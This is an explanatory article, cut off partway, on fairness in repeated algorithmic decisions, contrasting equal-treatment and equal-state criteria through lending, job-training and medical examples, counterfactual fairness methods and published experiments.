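# Equal treatment and equal states in sequential decisions: when the two fairness criteria conflict

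## Two meanings of fairness when decisions repeat

Equal treatment and equal states are two criteria for judging whether a series of decisions is fair to different groups. Equal treatment means that a bank, an employer or a public agency decides the same way regardless of a person's race, sex or other group characteristic. Equal states means that the decisions bring the groups to the same position in the long run, for example the same skill level, health or credit score. Both criteria come up in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies discrimination by automated decision systems.

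Much of the research in that field looks at a single moment. For example, a researcher takes a fixed set of loan applicants and checks whether an algorithm accepts different groups at equal rates. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static fairness and contrasts it with long-term fairness, which follows people over many rounds of decisions. In one of its examples, a city sends more police officers to one district, the officers report more incidents there, and the city uses those reports to justify sending still more officers.

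Researchers most often use lending as their example. A borrower who repays a loan earns the bank a profit and raises her credit score. A borrower who defaults costs the bank money and lowers her score, which the bank will check the next time she applies. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies one round of this loop under two common fairness tests: lending to both groups at the same rate, and lending at the same rate to those members of each group who would repay. It proves that lending under either test can raise, leave unchanged or lower the average score of the disadvantaged group, which the test is meant to protect. The harm comes from loans to people who are likely to default.

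### How a sequential decision problem works

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes it with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. In each period, the decision-maker observes the present state (where a person or group stands) and takes an action, here called a decision. A reward follows immediately. The environment, which is everything outside the decision-maker that determines what follows from a state and a decision, then produces the next state. A policy, or decision rule, is a function that maps what the decision-maker knows about someone to a decision or to the probability of a decision.

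The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present decision. Earlier history matters only through its effect on the present state. This is a strong assumption for questions of fairness. If a group was shut out of credit for decades, the model leaves out that exclusion unless the group's present state reflects it.

The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

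G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one period later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, receiving a reward of 10 every period forever gives a return of 100. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) model lending this way in *Fairness with Dynamics*. The state is the bank's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, stored as two numbers that in effect tally the evidence for and against repayment. A repaid loan adds one to the first number and a default adds one to the second. In the model, a refusal can also increase the second number, because a rejected applicant may resort to more expensive credit and become poorer, so one refusal makes later ones more likely.

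In a one-off decision, the applicant's state is given, and we can judge only how the bank responds to it. When decisions repeat, the state depends partly on the bank's earlier decisions, so it makes sense to ask whether the states are fair as well. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, also count hiring, insurance pricing and fraud detection as repeated decisions. They point out that a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its knowledge of a group depends on how often it has approved applicants from that group before.

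### Whose reward

"Reward" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trying decisions and observing the results, the reward is whatever the decision-maker wants to maximise. In Gohar and colleagues' example, income is the state and the bank's profit is the reward. Fairness between groups, though, concerns what the groups get. Wen and colleagues therefore define separate rewards for the bank and the applicants. The bank's reward is expected profit minus an allowance for risk, and the applicants' reward is 1 whenever someone receives a loan offer.

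From here on, "reward" means what a group receives in one period from its state and the decision, not the decision-maker's profit or objective. The group's reward and the decision-maker's objective can move in opposite directions. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied policies that change the population they act on, again with lending as the example. They found that when the lender's loss counts only mistaken decisions, it can fall because applicants have become less qualified. The lender makes fewer mistakes because people who will almost certainly default are easy to refuse correctly, but the applicants are worse off.

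### The two criteria and the well-being gap

In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first paired the two criteria under the names "fair decision" and "fair state". They argued that neither guarantees equal well-being over the long run.

The fair-decision criterion requires that decisions be the same whatever the sensitive attribute, the group characteristic on which they should not wrongly depend. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, give one formal version, which they call action fairness. Write π(a | x, z) for the probability that policy π chooses decision a for a person with observed characteristics x and group z. The policy is fair in this sense if

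π(a | x, z) = π(a | x, z′)

for every decision, every set of characteristics and any two groups z and z′. In their example, two applicants with the same test score have the same chance of admission whatever their gender.

This formula requires the same rule for every group. In their simulations, Deng and colleagues used a stricter version, in which every group receives the same sequence of decisions even if the groups are in different states. The difference matters when the groups start in different states. "Train the least skilled first" ignores group membership, so it satisfies the formula, but it sends more training to whichever group has less skill. Some of the disagreement over what equal treatment can achieve arises because people mean different versions of it.

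The fair-state criterion requires the groups to reach the same state, or the same distribution of states, in the long run. Earlier papers used similar criteria. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, defined "social equality" as the case where the shares of qualified people in the two groups converge, whatever their starting values. Hu et al. (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making Through Deep Generative Models*, compare the groups' whole distributions at a late time step using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance people would have to move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

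*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) uses a measure that is similar to the fair-state criterion but different: it requires the groups to gain equally in qualifications over the whole process. If gain is counted in points of skill, a group that rises from 10 to 15 and a group that rises from 6 to 11 have gained equally, but they are still 4 points apart and so do not meet the fair-state criterion.

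A third approach is to judge fairness by long-term well-being itself, using the well-being gap, which is the difference that the sensitive attribute causes in the groups' expected return. Deng and colleagues write this gap as E[G(z₁)] − E[G(z₀)], the expected return if the group characteristic were z₁ minus the expected return if it were z₀. They split it into a direct and an indirect causal effect. In their set-up, the decision-maker maximises the same return that measures the groups' well-being, an assumption that suits a benevolent public agency better than it suits a bank.

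### Three sources of inequality

A gap in well-being between groups can have three sources. The first is the inherited gap, the difference in states that exists before the decision-maker acts, such as lower credit scores after years of exclusion. The second is the decisions themselves, for instance when a bank requires a higher score from one group. The third is the environment, which may affect the groups differently after an identical decision. Responsibility for the gap depends on its source. Deng and colleagues note that if the groups start in equal states and the environment affects them in the same way, any remaining gap comes entirely from the decisions.

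An environment can be biased in two ways. If the reward mechanism is biased, one group gets less reward for the same state and decision. Bian and colleagues describe two motorists with similar profiles who receive the same risk label and pay the same premium, but whose insurer approves or pays their claims at different rates. If the transition is biased, one group moves to a worse next state from the same state and decision. For example, a job-training programme may admit two groups equally, but trouble with transport or childcare may keep more members of one group from finishing. In data from a similar programme, Bian and colleagues found a gap of almost 20% between two demographic groups in the chance of getting an internship. That figure alone is not enough to distinguish a biased environment from an inherited gap.

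A biased transition is visible in the states because the group falls behind in skill or score. But a biased reward mechanism may leave the states unchanged, so an official who tracks only skill would not detect it.

Deng and colleagues use the term dynamics fairness for an environment with neither bias, meaning that the sensitive attribute has no direct causal effect on the reward or on the next state. It may still have an indirect effect, through the group's current state or the decision-maker's actions. Mouzannar and colleagues had already ruled out a biased transition by assuming that both groups respond to selection in exactly the same way.

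### The six-panel figure

Deng and colleagues illustrate their whole argument in one figure, a grid of three columns and two rows. The columns represent three aims: fair decisions, fair states and fair long-term well-being. One row has a fair environment and the other an unfair one. Each panel plots the states of an advantaged group (red) and a disadvantaged group (blue) over time, next to a small histogram of their future returns. Solid green circles mark periods in which both groups receive the same decision, and hollow red circles mark decisions tailored to the sensitive attribute.

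Under fair decisions, the disadvantaged group receives the same treatment as everyone else despite starting lower. In the fair environment, the lower start is its only disadvantage, and identical decisions give it no extra help to overcome it. In the unfair environment, the group also faces bias, and identical decisions correct neither the bias nor the lower start.

In the middle column, the decision-maker acts on the disadvantaged group's state until it equals the other group's. In the fair environment, this is enough to make the groups equal from then on, because equal states and equal decisions bring equal rewards. In the unfair environment, the groups' returns can still differ after their states become equal if the reward mechanism is biased.

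The right-hand column shows the case where the goal is equal well-being. In the unfair environment, this generally means giving up both of the other criteria. The decision-maker has to adopt a compensatory policy, which treats the disadvantaged group more favourably to equalise returns. In the fair environment, a star marks the case where the three aims agree. Once the inherited gap has gone, the same decisions keep the groups in the same state with the same prospects.

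The figure illustrates an argument and reports no measurements. It represents each group's state as a single number, and it doesn't show how long the inherited gap takes to close or how much the advantaged group loses as it closes.

### A running example

A small invented example illustrates the criteria. Group A starts at skill 10 and group B at skill 6, so the inherited gap is 4. In each period, a training office divides two units of training between the groups, and each unit raises the receiving group's skill by 1. Members of both groups then work and earn 1 per unit of skill. At their starting skills, A would earn 10 per period and B would earn 6. In the biased version, employers pay B only 0.8 per unit of skill, so B would start at 4.8.

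Skill is the state, the split of the two units is the decision, and the rise in skill is the transition. Pay is the reward, and total pay over the periods is the return. The return excludes the office's own concerns, such as its budget or the number of courses it fills. In both versions, a unit of training raises skill as much for B as for A, so any bias in the example must be in the reward mechanism. Read strictly, the fair-decision criterion requires one unit for each group in each period. The fair-state criterion requires equal skill at the end, and the third view concerns total pay.

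The closest published work to the example is *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022), a simulation inspired by a system at Austria's public employment service. Two groups of job-seekers differ in average skill, and the service gives help that raises skills. The labour market is unbiased in some runs, and in others it favours the privileged group even when skills are equal. Unlike in the example, the service sees only part of each person's skill, and its help adds less the closer someone is to a ceiling. In the example a unit of help always adds 1, which simplifies the arithmetic but removes one way in which equal help could narrow a gap.

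The disagreements ahead can be stated as questions about A and B. One is whether B ever catches up if both groups get the same training. Another is how much equal skill is worth to B if employers pay B less for it. Others are whether any single policy could satisfy both criteria, and how an outsider could tell from data that the pay is biased. Even if an office knew the answers, the law might forbid it to give B more on the basis of group membership.

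## The case for deciding the same way for every group

According to Deng and colleagues, the fair-decision criterion is popular because people usually expect a decision-maker to offer every group the same resources and opportunities. This expectation rests on impartiality between individuals. Suppose a loan officer has two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record, and she approves one and refuses the other because of their race. On this view, she has wronged the applicant she refused, even if her decision narrowed a gap between the two groups' averages. When places are limited, a compensatory policy also refuses some people because of their group.

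Defenders of equal treatment also argue that a decision-maker is responsible only for its own choices. A bank is responsible for its lending rule, but not for the schools or wages that left one group with lower credit scores. Deng and colleagues defend compensation where the environment is biased, but even they say that a decision-maker in a fair environment should minimize unequal treatment, partly because such treatment could widen the well-being gap.

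One practical argument for equal treatment is that an auditor can test for it today by taking a real application, changing the group recorded on it and running the rule again. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, agree that software can run such checks in almost any field. They think this ease is dangerous, because a system can pass while a clearly better alternative goes unnoticed. They also grant that a procedure such as race-blind medical decisions might earn trust and so improve later results.

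Equal treatment also doesn't require forecasting long-run effects. To bring two groups to equal skill in ten years, a training office has to predict how people and employers will respond to its courses. Such predictions can fail badly. In Liu and colleagues' lending model, for example, a rule meant to protect a group can lower its average score.

One version of equal treatment does need long-run estimates. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require that an algorithm never favour an action that is worse in the long run:

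Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) ⇒ P(a) ≥ P(a′)

Q\*(s, a) is the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and P(a) is the probability that the algorithm chooses a. The reward is the decision-maker's, such as a firm's productivity, so a firm may favour one pool of applicants only if hiring from it is better for the firm over time.

Jabbari and colleagues proved that learning under this rule can take time exponential in the number of states. In their example, one action moves the firm forward along a chain of states, the other sends it back to the start, and only the last state might hold a higher reward. Until the algorithm reaches that state, it cannot determine which action is better, so it has to choose by coin flip. With 20 states, it needs about a million flips on average to get there. A weaker requirement, which forbids favouring an action only if it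 is substantially worse, avoids the exponential growth in the number of states.

### Three readings and one applicant

"Deciding the same way" can mean three different things. The plainest is the same action for both groups in every period t, whatever their states:

aₜ(z) = aₜ(z′)

Another is the same rule for everyone in the same state s, whatever their group z:

π(a | s, z) = π(a | s)

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the most demanding reading. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, and had everything that her group membership affects changed accordingly:

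P(A(z′) = a | h) = P(A(z) = a | h)

Here h is what the decision-maker knows about her, including her actual group z, and A(z′) is the decision she would have received if she had been in group z′.

The running example of the training office illustrates the difference. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, skills run from 9 to 11 in A (average 10) and from 5 to 7 in B (average 6), and the office can provide an average of three hours of advanced training per person. One applicant from B has a skill of 7.

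If everyone gets the same action, she gets three hours. Suppose instead that the office uses the same rule for both groups and gives everyone one hour for each point of skill above 5. She then gets two hours. To be counterfactually fair, the office has to work out what her skill would have been in group A. She is one point above B's average. If the whole gap between the groups' averages comes from group membership, and she would have been one point above the average in A too, her skill there would have been 11. The office can apply its formula to the average of 7 and 11, which is 9, and she gets four hours. Someone in A with a skill of 11 would have had a skill of 7 in B, so they also get four.

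The ranking reverses if the office gives more training to people with less skill. If it gives one hour for each point below 11, she gets four hours under the common rule and two under the counterfactually fair version. So counterfactual fairness helps the disadvantaged group when the benefit goes to people in high states, but it can leave that group with less when the benefit goes to people in need.

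### One threshold for everyone

The best-developed argument for a common standard is about risk. In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike.

The later version works this out for diabetes screening. A test costs c, counting discomfort and lost time as well as money, and early treatment brings a benefit b to someone who has the disease. For a person with risk r, the expected gain from the test is rb − c, which is positive when

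r > c / b

If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, everyone with a risk above 2% should take the test. That threshold depends only on the benefit and the burden, not on the patient's group. If a clinic moves the threshold for one group, it either tests people who would be better off without the test or misses people who would benefit.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with survey data on about 15,000 American adults. At a threshold of 1.5%, the clinic would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans. To screen 75% of each group, it would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then go without a test, and some White Americans at low risk would take one they don't need.

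But the argument depends on true risk, and the clinic may have to use the patient's group to estimate it. Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that leaves out race underestimates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time, and men with the same score about 65%.

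The single-threshold argument therefore conflicts with the same-rule formula if the state consists of age and body mass index, because two patients with identical records can get different decisions. The two agree only if the state is the true risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that risk should take priority, because using a score that means different things for different groups amounts to applying the wrong thresholds. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses one cut-off on the risk score for all groups to comply with discrimination law. By the reasoning in the diabetes example, this holds everyone to the same standard only if the score is equally accurate for each group.

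Risk scores can be accurate on average for every group and still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that estimates risk from postcodes alone. If Black and White applicants from the same area default at the same rate, the scores are correct on average for both groups. But because the scores ignore income and credit history, the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

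The derivation also assumes that a decision affects only the person who receives it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold can fail where wider or longer-term effects dominate, which is a large concession when decisions are repeated. They give the example of a bank that might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

### Past disadvantage inside the state

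The main objection to a group-blind rule is that its decisions still depend on the state, which may reflect past discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Their risk of default is real, so a bank that applies a single threshold to everyone refuses them, and they lose a loan as well as a job to the employers' prejudice. One refusal can then lead to others, as in Wen and colleagues' lending model.

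Ignoring group membership can even create unfairness. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, the model can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and the overcharge disappears.

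Defenders of equal treatment can answer this objection with counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that group membership does not affect. In the insurance example, the decision would depend on aggressiveness, which the insurer has to infer. In the training example, it would depend on how far the applicant is above her group's average.

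Under this reply, an auditor can no longer check the rule by changing one entry on a form, and instead needs a causal model of how group membership shapes people's lives. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and what counts as close to the actual one. It's not obvious, for instance, whether a woman would have gone to the same school if she had been a man.

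Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, meaning it gives each decision to the same share of every group, and show that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The training example fits the first result, since both groups end up with between two and four hours and the same average. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. But if Rosenblatt and Witter are even roughly right, a defender of equal treatment who adopts counterfactual fairness has also accepted equal rates, which is incompatible with the single-threshold argument.

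Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that if an applicant with a given test score might have had any other score had her race been different, the only counterfactually fair admissions policy is a lottery. In their simulation of a million applicants competing for 250,000 places, some other policies admitted both more disadvantaged applicants and a better-prepared class than the lottery did. A lottery is not the only option if changing an applicant's race would shift her score by a fixed number of points, because a college can then be counterfactually fair by setting the two groups' cut-offs that many points apart. The main method for repeated decisions relies on an assumption similar to this fixed shift.

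### Counterfactual fairness over many decisions

When decisions repeat, a person's group can affect her first state and, through earlier states and decisions, each later one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, remove this influence from the data before an algorithm learns a policy from it. They start with records of past decisions that give each person's group and her state, action and reward in every period.

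The first step is to fit a model, μ(s, a, z), that predicts the average next state and reward from the present state, the action and the group. The difference between a person's actual next state and the predicted one is her background noise for that period. It stands for everything about her that her group, present state and the action don't explain.

They then reconstruct her history as if she had belonged to group z′. For the first period they shift her state by the difference between the group averages, as the training office did above. For each later period they calculate

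ŝₜ(z′) = μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′) + [sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z)]

The bracket contains her noise. The term before it is the model's prediction for a member of z′ who started from her reconstructed state and received the same action. Suppose the applicant with skill 7 received two hours of training, the model predicted that she would reach 8, and she reached 8.5, so her noise is 0.5. If the model predicts that a member of A with skill 11 would reach 12.5 after the same two hours, her reconstructed skill in A is 13. Her actual and reconstructed skills are now 4.5 points apart instead of 4. The calculation has to run in order from the first period because each step uses the result of the previous one.

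Wang and colleagues replace each state with a list of the states the person would have in each group, and each reward with an average of her rewards across the groups. The list is the same whichever group she belongs to, so a policy that depends only on the list is counterfactually fair. They pass the new data to fitted Q iteration, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action by repeated regression. They also prove that if the environment works the same way in every period, the best policy of this type needs only the latest list.

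The method assumes additive noise:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + Uₜ

The same must hold for the reward, so a given stroke of luck must add the same number of points in every group. If skills in A are twice as spread out as in B, someone one point above average in B might have been two points above average in A, and the method would reconstruct the wrong skill.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replaced additivity with the weaker assumption that more noise always leads to a higher state or reward, though the size of the increase can differ between groups. Under this assumption, a person keeps the same rank in either group. If she did better than 80% of people in her group with the same previous state and action, the method gives her the 80th-percentile result for people in the other group with her reconstructed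 previous state and that action. In simulations with non-additive noise, the new method was fairer than Wang and colleagues' method and earned a higher return.

The weaker assumption still requires a single noise term for each component of the state, and it requires that each person would keep the same rank in another group. Data cannot confirm the second requirement because nobody observes the same person in two groups. Both methods give each person exactly one counterfactual state, so they avoid the conditions that force a lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would expect cases with only one counterfactual state per person to be the exception.

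Fairness of this kind can lower returns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a test on artificial data in their paper on *PyCFRL*, a software package for the additive method. A policy that left out the sensitive attribute had a return of 8.588, but 45% of its decisions would have changed had the person belonged to the other group. The counterfactually fair policy reduced that share to 4%, with a return of 7.358, about 14% lower.

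### The PowerED study

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to PowerED, a randomised trial of patients at risk of harm from opioids. In one arm, a reinforcement learning system chose a treatment for each patient every week for 12 weeks. The options were an automated call of less than five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, and a 20-minute call with a live counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the system had to decide who most needed it.

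The state included patients' reports of pain. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. A system without data on ethnicity could therefore underestimate their pain and give them fewer live calls.

The analysis covers the 207 patients in that arm. The state consists of weekly scores for pain and for how much pain interferes with daily life, and the reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported score for risky opioid use. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 80% of the data, evaluated them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed the same trial with 50 repetitions. The table shows the average share of decisions that would have changed if the patient had belonged to the other group, so 0 is perfect fairness.

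| Sensitive attribute | 2025: attribute used | 2025: attribute left out | 2025: additive method | 2026: attribute left out | 2026: additive method | 2026: distribution mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

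The policy that used the sensitive attribute tended to give more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method greatly improved fair access to counsellors. It did improve on that policy, but most of the improvement came from leaving the attribute out. The additive method lowered the unfairness figure by only a further 0.01 to 0.05, and results varied by about that much between seeds. In the reanalysis, it did slightly worse than leaving the attribute out for sex and ethnicity. Distribution mapping helped more clearly for education and ethnicity, but it did worst of the three for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little connection with the pain scores, so that errors in the reconstruction outweighed any gain.

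Counterfactual fairness seems to have barely reduced the return. For ethnicity, Wang and colleagues' method had an estimated return of 56.93, compared with 57.00 for the policy that left ethnicity out. But choosing calls at random had an estimated return of 56.54, so by this estimate it made little difference which call a patient received. PowerED is therefore weak evidence that counterfactual fairness reduces returns only slightly where decisions matter more.

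The fairness figures are also estimates, because both teams had to model what the decisions would have been in the other group. Zhang and colleagues used their own reconstruction procedure for this, which may favour their method.

### What stays outside the decision

Wang and colleagues' definition covers each new decision but holds the earlier ones fixed, on the grounds that nobody can undo them. If the system denied a patient live calls for ten weeks because of her ethnicity, the definition compares her with a version of herself from another group who also went without live calls for ten weeks. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that requires the decision to be the same for any sequence of past actions. This would correct for earlier unfair decisions but lower the return the policy can achieve.

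Neither definition constrains what happens after the decision. In the training example, the applicant with skill 7 and her counterpart in A with skill 11 both get four hours. If an hour of training raises skill equally in both groups, she is still 4 points behind afterwards. If employers pay B less for the same skill, they still will after the training. The method averages rewards across groups when it prepares the data, but only to help the algorithm find a policy with a higher return, and this doesn't change anyone's actual pay. A defender of equal treatment can accept these outcomes because the office didn't create the skill gap and doesn't set wages.

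## The case for bringing groups to the same state

People who want equal states argue that group B's members did not create the four-point gap between groups A and B. Defenders of equal treatment can say the same of the training office. But if schools shut out group B for decades, B's lower skill results from that injustice, and an office that takes present skill as given allows the injustice to continue. If the gap comes from luck, such as where people were born, A's members did nothing to deserve their lead.

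Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, presents the argument from luck in stages. First, some people receive goods like manna from the sky, having done nothing to earn more than others. Next, people work equally hard and equally well, but some have better soil. Then the soil is the same but inborn talent differs. Finally, only effort differs, though the ability to make an effort may be another inborn talent. Someone who calls the first inequality arbitrary has to explain where in the series the arbitrariness ends. Parfit warns that the argument may show only that the better-off have no principled objection to redistribution. A utilitarian could agree and then distribute the goods to produce the largest total benefit, which may not be an equal distribution.

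Parfit also separates two reasons for wanting equality, and the office's defence that "we didn't cause it" matters differently for each. On what he calls the telic view, inequality is bad in itself, so there is a reason to reduce it whatever its origin. On the deontic view, equality is a matter of how we ought to act, and some versions cover only the inequalities we produce ourselves. A bank that accepted such a version could leave an inherited gap alone, unless it had helped create it.

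The argument is stronger when decisions repeat. If each group gets one unit of training per period, A's skill goes from 10 to 11 to 12 while B's goes from 6 to 7 to 8, and the difference stays at 4. If the office instead gives both units to B for two periods, both groups end up at 10. From then on, in an unbiased environment, identical training keeps them equal. The unequal treatment is temporary, but it leaves A with a skill of 10 after two periods instead of 12.

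### Merit and inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make a related criticism of most definitions of algorithmic fairness. They use "merit" for whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and "outcome" for what the person cares about, such as income. The usual definitions ask whether people of equal merit get equal treatment. One of them, predictive parity, requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit M:

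E[M | hired, z₁] = E[M | hired, z₀]

Suppose workers are either productive or not, and an employer can always tell which. If it hires purely for profit, its decisions satisfy equal treatment, no matter why one group is less productive.

Kasy and Abebe give an example in which hiring becomes fairer by the standard of predictive parity while inequality increases. Half of the people in each of two equal groups are productive. Members of the advantaged group have an income of 1 from other sources, and a job adds 1 to anyone's income. With a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged workers, the employer hires all of them and the productive members of the advantaged group. Three-quarters of the population then have an income of 1 and the rest have 2. The hiring fails predictive parity because average merit among the people hired is 1 in the advantaged group and 0.5 in the other. When the subsidy ends,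 the employer hires only productive workers and achieves parity, but a quarter of the population now has no income. The gap between the groups' average incomes doubles from 0.5 to 1. The example leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy, so we cannot use it to judge whether the subsidy is worth having.

They find a similar pattern in the COMPAS data on American defendants. They compare the actual risk scores with two alternatives: scores one point lower for Black defendants and one point higher for white defendants, and scores that predict reoffending perfectly. The table gives the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended, and the estimated average time in jail for all defendants.

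| Scores | Reoffended, Black | Reoffended, white | Days in jail, Black | Days in jail, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 |
| Actual | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 |

The scores become fairer from top to bottom by the standard of predictive parity, while the racial gap in jail time rises from about 12 days to about 23. Kasy and Abebe describe inequality as growing at each step, but nearly all of the increase in the racial gap comes from the first step. Perfect prediction leaves that gap almost unchanged but widens the spread in jail time among all defendants, raising the interquartile range from 25 days to 60. The estimates also assume that defendants with the same recorded features get higher or lower scores for reasons unrelated to their jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

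This work supports judging decisions by the states they leave people in, but it does not quite support the fair-state criterion, because Kasy and Abebe also object to inequality within groups. Two groups can meet the criterion by having identical distributions of skill, even if each contains a few experts and many people with no skills.

### Measuring how far apart two groups are

To train an algorithm to equalise states, someone has to turn the gap into a number. Hu et al. use the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions at a later time T. When two groups have the same number of people, n, on a single scale, the calculation is simple. Line up each group from lowest to highest, pair people by rank, and average the differences:

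W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If A's members have skills of 9, 10 and 11 and B's have 5, 6 and 7, each pair is 4 apart and the distance is 4. If A's members have 8, 10 and 12 and B's all have 10, the averages are equal but the distance is (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.33, so the measure also reflects differences in spread. Where the state has several features, such as income and credit score, people cannot be ranked in a single order, so the calculation uses whichever pairing makes the average difference smallest.

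Hu et al. compare the distributions that would arise if the new policy made every decision up to time T. Past data alone would not show these distributions, because the data reflect the old policy. Group membership affects later states partly through the bank's decisions and partly through factors the bank does not control, such as lower pay. A policy can change only the effects of the bank's decisions, so to bring the distance to zero it has to use them to offset the other effects. Hu et al. accept that this may be impossible for a policy that has to ignore group membership.

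### What equal states do for a common rule

Hu et al. prove that when the distance is small, a rule that ignores group membership must give the groups similar results. Let f be such a rule, one that turns a state into a probability of acceptance. Suppose it is smooth, meaning that a change of one unit in the state changes the probability by at most l_f. If the groups are a distance d apart, then

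gap in acceptance rates ≤ l_f · d

When we pair people up as before, the two probabilities in each pair differ by at most l_f times the distance between the two people. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. For example, if one point of skill changes the probability by at most 0.05, the gap can be up to 20 percentage points at a distance of 4, but only 2.5 at a distance of 0.5.

The second part of the result concerns true-positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group whom the rule accepts:

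gap in true-positive rates ≤ (l_f + l_g) / P(y) · d

The function g maps a person's state to whether they are qualified, l_g measures its smoothness in the same way, and P(y) is the share of people who are qualified. This bound requires equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group is qualified. If l_g is also 0.05 and half of each group is qualified, the gap at a distance of 0.5 can be at most 10 points.

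The diabetes example makes precise the claim that equal treatment is fair in effect when groups are in the same state. A clinic could not apply one risk threshold and also screen the same share of each group, because the groups' risks differed. If the two distributions of risk were identical, a single threshold would screen the same share of each group.

A small but nonzero distance gives less protection, because a hard cut-off is not smooth. If everyone in one group has a credit score of 700 and everyone in the other has 699, the distance is 1, yet a bank with a cut-off of 700 accepts all of the first group and none of the second. The second bound also assumes that people in the same state are equally qualified regardless of group, which could be false in a biased environment.

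### The SimLoan and Taiwan experiments

Hu et al. look for a policy that minimises a weighted sum of the distance between the groups at time T, the prediction error, and the direct discrimination in each period. Direct discrimination is the average change in decisions if people's group changed and nothing else did. Reducing the distance can conflict with reducing direct discrimination, because favouring the disadvantaged group narrows the gap but counts as discrimination.

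The DeepLF method first trains one neural network to imitate past decisions and another to generate realistic histories of how people's states change. It then trains the new policy on these histories, regenerating them as the policy changes.

Hu et al. tested DeepLF on two datasets, each with 10,000 people and 10 time steps. SimLoan is an entirely artificial lending dataset with six features per person. The Taiwan dataset starts from real records of credit-card clients and simulates the later steps. They compared DeepLF with an ordinary neural network, the same network constrained to have equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates, and an earlier long-term method that had access to the simulation's true rules. They ran each experiment five times.

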